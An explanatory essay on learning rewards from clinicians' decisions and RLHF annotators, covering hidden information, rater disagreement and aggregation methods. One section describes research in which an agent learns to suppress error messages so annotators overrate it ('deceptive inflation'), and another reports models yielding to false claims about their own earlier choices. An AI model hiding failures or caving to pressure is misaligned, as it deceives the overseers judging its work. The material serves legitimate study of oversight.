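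Unfortunately, these tasks need annotators least. Even where developers still want comparisons, people may not be the best source. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large effort to collect preference data using both people and AI models. It reports that language models were more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and coding, partly because the annotators were not experts in every area.

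However, AI judges cannot replace a return visit. Wu tried a version of the swap on fifteen language models by telling them that they had chosen the other response. Nine corrected the false claim almost every time, but some did so only because their earlier reasoning was still visible. When that reasoning was removed, one model's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5% to 52%. When the experimenter stated a model's choice correctly but pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

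A more promising use of checkable tasks is to mix them in with the others. If an annotator often prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one on questions of fact, developers could estimate the size of that bias and correct for it elsewhere, as part of modelling how reliable each rater is. The correction depends on another normative assumption, that fluency misleads the annotator as much about advice or tact as it does about facts. Developers can't confirm this, because advice and tact have no equivalent of a patient's return visit.

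Users' later outcomes could supply some of the missing evidence. A user who comes back the next day with the same question is a little like a patient who comes back with pneumonia. This evidence would again be one-sided, because nobody finds out how the rejected answer would have worked. It would also be weaker, because many things affect whether people come back.

For a condolence letter, there may be no later fact that shows whether the annotators chose well. Developers can ask a more careful panel to review the annotators' choices, which should catch carelessness. But if the panel also likes long, confident letters, its review will have the same weakness as comparing clinicians with their colleagues, and the learner will treat the shared error as the aim.

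## What if the teacher and the learner see different information?

A clinician at the bedside notices that a patient is pale, hears from the family what the patient would have wanted, and knows which treatments the night team has already tried. Little of this reaches the chart in a form that an algorithm can use. A learner that tries to explain the clinician's decisions from the chart alone may mistake a sound choice for an error, or attribute an odd value to the clinician. For example, if frail older patients have asked their doctors not to treat them aggressively, the charts show only that their low blood pressure went untreated. The learner then infers that clinicians care less about low blood pressure in older patients.

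### A hundred identical charts

Suppose 100 patients with low blood pressure have identical charts. Seventy-five of them are short of fluid. The other 25 already have fluid in their lungs, which the clinician can hear through a stethoscope but doesn't record. The chance of death depends on the treatment (the numbers are invented):

| | Chance of death with fluid | Chance of death with a vasopressor |
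|---|---|---|
| 75 patients short of fluid | 8% | 16% |
| 25 patients with fluid in the lungs | 64% | 32% |

The clinicians give fluid to the first group and a vasopressor to the second. Every patient gets the better treatment, and 14 of the 100 die.

An IRL learner's data contain a single state, in which clinicians chose fluid 75% of the time. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with a β of 1, it infers that fluid is worth 1.10 more than a vasopressor for all these patients, and it treats the 25 vasopressor choices as mistakes. A policy that maximizes this reward gives everyone fluid, and 22 patients die. Giving everyone a vasopressor would have led to 20 deaths. A system that copies the clinicians' proportions, giving a vasopressor to a random quarter of the patients, does only slightly better than giving everyone fluid. It can expect between 21 and 22 deaths, because its data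 don't identify the patients who need a vasopressor.

Looking at outcomes makes the error more convincing. In the charts, 8% of the patients who got fluid died, against 32% of those who got a vasopressor. Vasopressors halved the risk for the patients who received them, but the charts make them seem to quadruple it. This is called confounding, which happens when something outside the record, here the state of the lungs, affects both the treatment and the outcome. Reweighting old charts to test a new policy has the same flaw, and would predict only 8 deaths if everyone got fluid.

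### How much might be missing?

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) open their argument in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a very similar example. They point out that two explanations fit such charts equally well. Either some of the doctors chose badly, or all of them chose well for a reason nobody recorded. Someone who trusts the data collection will prefer the first explanation. Benac and colleagues instead trust the doctors, and ask how much information would have to be missing for the recorded decisions to look right.

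Their method has two stages. The first is ordinary IRL, which fits one reward function to all the patients. The second freezes that reward function and gives each patient a private set of bonuses and penalties on the possible treatments. Each adjustment applies only around a particular kind of recorded condition, and training penalises the total size of the adjustments, so patients get only the adjustments their treatment seems to require. Among the hundred identical charts, each of the 25 patients with fluid in the lungs would need a bonus of more than 1.10 on vasopressors, enough to overturn the shared preference for fluid. The average size of the adjustments estimates how much information may be missing, but the method doesn't recover the missing facts.

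Benac and colleagues first tried this on simulated travellers who turn left or right at a junction according to a hidden instruction. Ordinary IRL predicted 67.9% of the moves at the junction and nearly all the moves elsewhere. With the adjustments, it predicted 99.6% at the junction. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one junction, 1.1 when a single instruction governed two junctions, and 2.7 when each of the two had its own instruction. It therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of junctions. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the average adjustment rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

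The real data came from 1,684 intensive-care admissions with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital, with hourly measurements.

| What the learner could see | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 clinical variables and the time | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| The time and a few uninformative variables | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| The time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

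We learn little about medicine from the jump to about 90%, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to that patient's own treatment. It reaches that figure even when the learner's only information is the time. The last column is more informative because it shows that useful variables shrink the adjustments and useless ones barely change them, as we would expect if the adjustments measure missing information.

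However, nobody knows how much of the remaining 5.63 comes from missing information. The method would count a tired doctor's slip or one team's bad habit the same as an unrecorded stethoscope finding. It would not count a mistake that all the doctors share, because the first stage would include that mistake in the shared reward function. Bovenzi and colleagues, working with similar patients, made the opposite assumption, that unusual decisions are mistakes, and dropped the patients whose treatment departed furthest from the consensus. Their method would tend to discard the 25 patients with fluid in the lungs. Neither method uses patient outcomes to check its assumption.

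### Doctors who know more and still make mistakes

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) checked this in *Diagnosing Physician Error* for emergency patients who might have been having a heart attack. A blocked heart artery can feel much like acid reflux. The definitive test, which involves passing an instrument into the arteries, is expensive and carries some risk. Doctors can order a stress test first, but they still have to judge which patients need testing at all.

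The study covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a highly ranked US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient, all available at the start of the visit, to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage. They looked at new patients for whom the doctor's decision conflicted with the predicted risk. Their framework allows for doctors having information that the record lacks, so they used later results to judge whether the doctor or the model had been right.

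Over-testing was easier to measure than under-testing, because the tested patients had results. Among them, the share who were then treated ranged from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. Tests in the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. Overall, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common ceiling for good value. Whatever doctors had noticed about the low-risk patients, testing seldom led them to treat a blockage.

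Under-testing is harder to establish because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group. The model's predictions implied that testing the other high-risk patients would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible, and they identified part of the reason. Doctors had seen many patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, which the main model did not have. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Judging doctors by the original model would therefore have counted much sound judgement as error.

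The doctors still missed some high-risk patients. Guidelines suggest considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is above 2%. Among untested patients, the rate was 1.1% overall, but 15.6% in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8% in the next. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, it was still 4.3%. Doctors who had recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

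The most direct evidence comes from comparing patients who arrived during different shifts. Triage staff send more patients for testing on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, arriving on the shifts with the most testing rather than the least reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Across all patients, more testing had no significant effect on health.

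This comparison assumes that the shifts differ only in how much they test. Patients' recorded characteristics were similar across shifts, apart from a very small difference in predicted risk. If the shifts that test more were also better in other ways, low-risk patients should have benefited too, and they did not. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested. Depending on the assumptions, the missing tests equal 15.6% to 99.5% of the number that doctors now carry out, so the evidence that under-testing exists is much better than the evidence about its size. National insurance claims also show both problems, but they lack the ECGs and shift times that made the hospital study convincing.

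Clinical reward inference is difficult because the same doctors knew more than the model about some things and were wrong about others. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of the same type for predicting actual risk used 224. The doctors also tested patients with chest pain far more often than predicted risk would justify. A learner can therefore lack what the doctor saw of the patient while having laboratory results that the doctor underweighted.

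Mullainathan and Obermeyer could use outcomes to help separate knowledge from error only because they had already decided what the doctors should be trying to achieve. They took the 2% threshold and the price of a year of life from guidelines and health economics. A learner trying to infer the doctors' aims would need a normative assumption in place of these figures.

### When the annotator sees less than the model

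In RLHF it is usually the annotator who is short of information. A chat model may read several web pages and show only its answer, and an agent that installs software may leave a log too long for anyone to read. Lang and colleagues add this to the usual picture of the annotator in three steps:

1. The annotator sees part of what happened.
2. From that part, the annotator forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it.
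3. The annotator makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between the *expected* rewards under that belief.

Standard RLHF leaves out the first two steps and treats the choice as a response to what really happened. The reward it learns for a course of events s is therefore

G<sub>obs</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where o is what the annotator sees when s happens, B is the annotator's belief and G is the true total reward. In other words, the reward model learns how good things look. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem.

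One of their examples is an agent that has installed the drivers for a graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools for the chip. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed installation subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short piece of code to the command to suppress error messages in the log, which is all the annotator sees. Hiding a failure this way reduces the reward by a further 1.

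If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1. Or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. An annotator who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2, so a hidden failure looks 3 points better than it is. If installation works half the time, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although it is worth 3.

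| What the agent does next | True value, installation works 50% of the time | Apparent value, annotator 50% suspicious | True value, installation works 10% of the time | Apparent value, annotator 90% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and shows any errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

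(Bold marks the best option in each column.)

In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the trained agent hides its errors. Its policy looks better to annotators than the truly best policy does, and they overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

More suspicious annotators would prevent this. Once they think a hidden failure is more than five-sixths likely, hiding errors no longer looks better to them than showing them. But suspicion can cause a different problem when installation rarely works, as the last two columns show. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, but annotators now suspect a cover-up when the log is short. The trained agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to them than a short log. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up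 real value so that annotators will underestimate its performance less.

Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons. They prove that, under these assumptions, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't establish how common this is with real annotators, whose beliefs are much less orderly than those in the model.

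### Correcting for what annotators believe

A learner given the annotators' beliefs could try to correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated annotators in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed. The corrected version found the best policy in three of the settings, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

It failed in the first case in the table, where a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons therefore determine only an average of the rewards for success with and without suppression, weighted by how likely the annotator thinks each one is. A reward function that gives a very large bonus to success with errors suppressed, balanced by a lower reward for ordinary success, fits every comparison. An agent trained on it will suppress errors even though the learner has modelled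 the annotator's beliefs perfectly.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge behaviour by a few features and score it by adding up the features they think are present, since real annotators don't assign probabilities to complete sequences of events. In one of their examples, annotators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed on video to be holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner that knew the annotators believed the hand was holding the ball could attribute their approval to grasping, which is what they wanted, rather than to hovering near the ball.

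The same correction can work for computer programs. Suppose an annotator gives 2 points to every valid program, including one with a security hole that the annotator has missed. If the annotator never notices a hole in any program, the scores contain no information about how bad holes are, and even a reward function that favours holes fits the scores. But if the annotator notices a hole in another program and gives it −3, the learner can infer that a hole lowers the score by 5 points, and that the first program also deserved −3.

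The learner can use the mistaken judgement this way only if it knows that the first program contained a hole and that the annotator missed it. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply the features and estimate the annotator's beliefs, and they prove that an approximate account of those beliefs can be enough if it is flexible in the right way. They have not tried this on real annotators. Their framework also covers cases where showing annotators more of the record would not help because they can already see everything but can't understand it, such as when they judge a difficult mathematical proof.

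Annotators also have beliefs about what the system will be able to do after training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car is slightly clumsy, following that preference may send it off the cliff.

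They tested this in a small simulated grid with cliffs, where they could make the agent take random steps. When half the steps were random, simulated annotators who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for annotators who expected no random steps. When no steps were random, annotators who expected half of them to be random reduced the return from 7.92 to 3.47. Accurate beliefs usually produced the best return, but not always.

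Dandekar and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated car, one with faster driving and one with more cautious driving. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious option more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis included only 46 people in each group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that such beliefs can affect comparisons, but weak evidence about how much they do in ordinary annotation.

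### Who needs the missing information?

In both the hospital and RLHF, a teacher's choice depends on a view of the situation that the learner doesn't share, and a standard learner attributes the effect of that difference to the teacher's values or to random error. The teacher usually knows more than the learner in the hospital and less in RLHF. But doctors sometimes overlook useful data in the chart, and annotators may know facts about a situation that never appear in the prompt, which is one reason they disagree with each other.

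The right remedy depends on whether the teacher or the learner has more information. A clinical learner needs more of what the clinician knew, so hospitals could record bedside findings and patients' wishes in a form the learner can use. Where they can't, the final decision should stay with someone who can examine the patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer similarly recommend showing doctors the predicted risk so they can combine it with what they have seen themselves.

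Deferring to the teacher works poorly when the teacher is an annotator looking at a misleading log, because training harder on that annotator's judgements strengthens the agent's incentive to produce misleading logs. In this case, the annotator needs more information. Developers can show annotators what the agent did as well as what it reported, and Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling them about the agent's known limits and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. Full inspection is expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgements with many cheaper ones. They would also like annotators to be able to question the agent about what happened, but nobody yet knows how to make sure its answers reflect the information it has.

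Developers can save the complete log together with exactly what appeared on the annotator's screen, and later ask another annotator to judge the same behaviour with the missing part restored. Hospitals can't do the same, because nobody can go back and listen to the patient's lungs as they sounded at the time.

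## What should a learner make of disagreement among raters?

Two raters who see the same record will still sometimes disagree. One may have made a mistake and might answer differently tomorrow, or one may be better at rating. It may also be that both understand the answer perfectly well but want different things from it.

Raters may disagree because of random error, differing skill or differing values, and each cause calls for a different response. Random error averages out, so the learner needs more judgements. If raters differ in skill, the learner should give the better ones more weight or correct for the others' habits. Neither approach resolves a difference in values, because more judgements only measure the split more precisely, and giving one rater more weight amounts to choosing whose wishes the system will serve. The learner can't tell from a single disagreement which of these causes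 produced it.

### Error rates without a right answer

Raters disagreed in medicine long before chat models existed. Without knowing the correct answers, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often individual clinicians make mistakes. According to R Documentation's *anesthesia*, their data came from five anaesthetists who used standard forms to rate the health of 45 patients having operations. One of the five rated the forms three times, several weeks apart.

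The task looks circular. If we knew the truth, we could count each clinician's mistakes, and if we knew how often each clinician was mistaken, we could work out the most likely truth. The algorithm starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. For every patient, guess the probability of each possible answer, for example from the share of clinicians who gave it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Estimate how common each answer is, and how often each clinician gives each rating to each kind of patient.
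3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, suppose four patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 of being fit for surgery. A clinician calls the first two fit and the others unfit. The probabilities add up to 2.5 fit patients, and the two the clinician called fit account for 1.7 of that total, so the estimated chance that this clinician recognises a fit patient is 68%.

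Step 3 multiplies the evidence together. In the notation of Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter from the manual of a statistics program, the probability that patient i belongs to category k is proportional to

π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1,k</sub>(y<sub>i,1</sub>) × θ<sub>2,k</sub>(y<sub>i,2</sub>) × …

where π<sub>k</sub> is how common the category is, y<sub>i,j</sub> is clinician j's rating, and θ<sub>j,k</sub> gives the chance of that rating from clinician j when k is the truth. Say two clinicians who are right 60% of the time call a patient unfit, and a third who is right 95% of the time says fit. If both answers are equally common, the products are 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 for fit and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 for unfit. The patient is 89% likely to be fit, although the vote was two to one against.

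The algorithm estimates how often each clinician makes each kind of error, which is more useful than a single accuracy score. A cautious clinician may call many fit patients unfit but almost never make the opposite mistake. A "fit" rating from that clinician is therefore much stronger evidence than an "unfit" rating.

All of this assumes that each patient has one true category and that, given the category, clinicians make mistakes independently. If most of them share a bad habit, the algorithm treats their agreement as a sign of skill and marks down the clinician without the habit, much as consensus pruning does. The ratings also can't rule out that everyone is usually wrong. Swapping every patient's inferred category between "fit" and "unfit", and reversing every clinician's error table to match, fits the ratings equally well. The same ambiguity arises with the murderous doctor who does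 the opposite of what he wants. The algorithm avoids the swapped answer only because its first guess follows the majority.

The same method is now used to correct labels from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people online to do small tasks. The crowdsourcing company Toloka includes an implementation, *DawidSkene*, in its software library, with the same two alternating steps. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators voted on which category products belonged to, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. The advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no annotators were adversarial, and rose to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed correct matches more often than they invented false ones. The test favoured the method because the simulation gave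 every product a true label.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to RLHF. The "patients" are pairs of responses, and the possible answers are that the first response is better, that the second is better, or that they are tied. The algorithm infers the true preference for each pair, and this determines which response training favours. Pairs on which reliable annotators disagree also count for less. A unanimous vote gets a consistency score of 1, while a three-to-two vote among equally reliable annotators gets only 0.03. But the training weight calculated from this score never falls below one half, so a contested pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

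Huang and colleagues openly assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference. They describe this assumption as a statistical device for combining votes that isn't meant to impose a single correct answer. But the language model trains on that preference as if it were the correct answer, so the distinction makes little difference to the outvoted annotators.

### Physicians grading a chat model

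Two studies from 2026 examine disagreement among experts. The larger, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, a dataset for testing how well AI models answer medical questions. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, the model's response and one written criterion, then marked whether the response met the criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

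Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the labels came from. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of it and the criterion explained 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

The 2.4% means few physicians were consistently harsher or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians can differ systematically without differing in harshness. Suppose one physician fails any response that doesn't recommend a hospital visit, another fails any response that alarms the patient, and both pass 77% of responses. Their identities would explain nothing in this analysis, even though their standards are quite different.

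The unexplained 81.8% doesn't measure disagreement alone, because it also includes obvious differences between good and bad responses on which the physicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to the physicians' judgement varying from one moment to the next, but their statistical model has no separate term for the response.

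Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. By a rough calculation, two physicians who assigned labels at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). They actually disagreed in 22.5%, about 36% less often than expected by chance. Some of this agreement beyond chance arises because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations according to what made them uncertain.

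| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no settled answer than when it did, perhaps because they could agree that a good response should admit the uncertainty. But when the conversation left out something important, such as the patient's age, each physician had to imagine it, and they may have imagined different patients. Two physicians with identical skill and values could then disagree. Adding the missing fact would be better than collecting more votes, because it takes less work and addresses the cause.

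The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though. Random error may account for much of the rest. Borgohain and Mariathas mention an earlier study in which pathologists who reread a certain kind of borderline breast biopsy agreed with their own first reading only 53% of the time. They can't estimate random error for HealthBench because, unlike Dawid and Skene's anaesthetist, no physician graded the same case twice. Also, 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to compare either grader against.

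### Three psychiatrists with three standards

The differences between raters are much easier to see in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses by four language models to messages invented to represent people with mental health problems. They rated them on eight five-point scales, for qualities such as correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising on examples.

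Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of the variation in ratings due to differences between the responses. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that touched on hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit disorder.

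In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent standard. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave high ratings to responses that were safe but not especially helpful. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so marked down safe responses that were cold or generic. The third stressed that users come from many cultures and situations that the model has no information about.

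These standards conflicted on the boundaries scale. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave a high score only when the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and 332 of the 360 received a 2. The psychiatrist who put safety first required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3, which reflects neither standard.

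Given Wu's experiment with swapped responses, an interview held after the rating looks like weak evidence of why someone gave a score. The boundaries scale is more convincing because the stated rule predicts the scores so well. The harm scores are confusing. Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that the strictest psychiatrist, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the least harm. But they later cite those high scores as evidence that this psychiatrist saw the most potential harm.

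The low ICCs also overstate the problem for RLHF to some extent. This version of the ICC counts consistent harshness as disagreement. If one psychiatrist scores every response a point lower than a colleague, the ICC falls, but the two would still choose the same response from any pair. Comparisons wouldn't help much on the boundaries scale, though, where a psychiatrist who gives nearly everything a 2 would call most pairs a tie.

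### Why do the two studies differ so much?

HealthBench's 2.4% and the psychiatrists' 0.087 to 0.295 measure different things. The first is the share of variation that comes from the physicians, so a low figure means they are similarly strict. The second is the share that comes from the responses, so a low figure means poor reliability. The HealthBench figure closest to the psychiatrists' pooled 0.269 is the rough 36% above, so overall agreement wasn't dramatically better in HealthBench. The clearest contrast is that the psychiatrists differed in their average strictness, by as much as 1.69 points on the boundaries scale, while the HealthBench physicians hardly did.

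The task explains part of this. A HealthBench physician checks one written criterion and answers yes or no. Whoever wrote the criterion had decided what a good response should contain, which settled many questions about values before grading began. The psychiatrists had to decide for themselves what counted as adequate boundaries, and a five-point scale left them plenty of room to be strict or lenient.

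The best evidence that the task affects how much raters agree comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), in which the same ten physicians did two tasks. They judged whether AI answers to medical questions were correct, with a reference answer on the screen, and they rated how difficult each question was. They had no joint training or discussion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.612 for correctness and, on a related measure, only 0.208 for difficulty.

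Other panels also agree more on concrete questions. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatment advice, and the reliability of their averaged ratings ran from 0.748 to 0.940. The reliability of one expert's ratings would be roughly 0.37 to 0.76, still well above the psychiatrists'. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who applied the same detailed criteria to AI responses. Agreement was substantial but uneven, and the responses that were difficult to rate were often plausible ones that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

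Panel size matters too, because one very strict person is a third of a panel of three but would barely affect the figures for 186 physicians. Jafari and colleagues also deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches. Their study shows, as they present it, that experts *can* have stable, conflicting standards, but it can't show how common this is among psychiatrists, let alone among annotators.

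### One reward for two groups

Suppose developers ignore all this and fit a single reward model to annotators' rankings of a chat model's three responses to a medically risky question. Response A answers in full, B answers with warnings, and C refuses. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A, because they would rather the model refuse than answer without warnings.

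| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (answer with warnings) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority of annotators prefer A to each of its rivals, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives B the highest score, 0.31 above A. This reward model therefore predicts that 58% of annotators will prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

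Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this always happens. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, which here is the annotator's group. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that political theorists have long studied.

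Training adjusts the scores until the average win rate the model predicts for each response matches its actual average win rate. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates.

B may well be the best choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of the annotators rank A last. Worryingly, though, B wins only because the developers included a refusal, C, among the responses. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. The reward model's ranking of two responses therefore depends on which other responses the annotators happened to compare.

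This gives annotators a reason to lie. If the majority pretend to prefer the refusal to the answer with warnings, B's average win rate falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness of the Borda count carries over to RLHF. Annotators paid by the example have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group of users who rate responses might.

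Clinical reward inference would give a different result for the same people. If the three options were treatments, patient charts would record only what each clinician did. Sixty per cent of similar patients would get A, 40% would get B, and none would get C, so an IRL learner would give A the highest reward. People with the same values could therefore lead one system to prefer A and the other to prefer B, only because one system learns from demonstrations and the other from comparisons.

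Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the 60% majority value responses A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the minority value them at 0, 2 and 1. Then A has the highest average value, at 6 against 1.4 for B. But if the majority value them at 10, 9 and 0, and the minority at 0, 10 and 5, B has the highest average, at 9.4 against 6 for A. Every annotator makes the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, however many it has.

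"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains it to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but seriously harms the few who need the grant.

If the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by average value. The standard method is therefore sound when annotators sometimes make random mistakes, but it can go wrong when they belong to groups that want different things.

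### What each remedy does with the minority

The same 60% and 40% are a useful test for the proposed remedies.

| Method | What happens to the 40% | Which response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward for everyone | Their votes count equally and blend with the rest | B |
| Weighting by reliability | They appear to be wrong on two of the three pairs, so their votes count for less or count in reverse | A |
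| Distribution of rewards, used cautiously | Their dislike of A shows up as a wide spread in A's score | B |
| Separate reward models | They get their own reward model | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |
| Adjudication | The adjudicator's verdict replaces theirs if the two differ | Depends on the adjudicator |

**Weighting by reliability** treats a minority view as an error, because it measures reliability by agreement with an answer inferred mostly from the majority. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) take this further by giving each rater a trust value that multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a rater's choices seem random, the trust value drifts towards zero. If a rater consistently opposes the inferred reward, the value becomes negative, and the learner treats each of that rater's choices as a preference for the rejected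 option.

This works very well against saboteurs who are outnumbered. With three reliable simulated raters and one who always leaned the wrong way, the method found the correct reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it failed in all 200, trusting the three and reversing the reliable rater's choices. Reversing both the reward and the trust in every rater fits the choices equally well, as with Dawid and Skene's algorithm. Hosseini and colleagues get the sign right by starting with equal trust and a reward of zero, so that the first step is in effect a majority vote. They state that the method needs a reliable majority. But a principled minority can look just like a group of saboteurs, and the developers could not tell from the comparisons that they were reversing someone's values.

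Reliability weighting is much safer when raters are checked against something other than each other, such as the radiologists' follow-up diagnoses or questions with known answers. Even then, an annotator's accuracy about facts is a poor reason to give their taste more weight.

**Learning a distribution of rewards** preserves evidence of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each response a range of possible scores, such as a mean and a variance. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the model wasn't told which criterion applied. The responses themselves could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop suggests that the combined scores also depended on information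 the model lacked, namely the criterion used for each pair.

They then tried it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For one version of the new model, the rate was 32.1% when they used its average score and 13.4% when they judged each response by the bottom end of its range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

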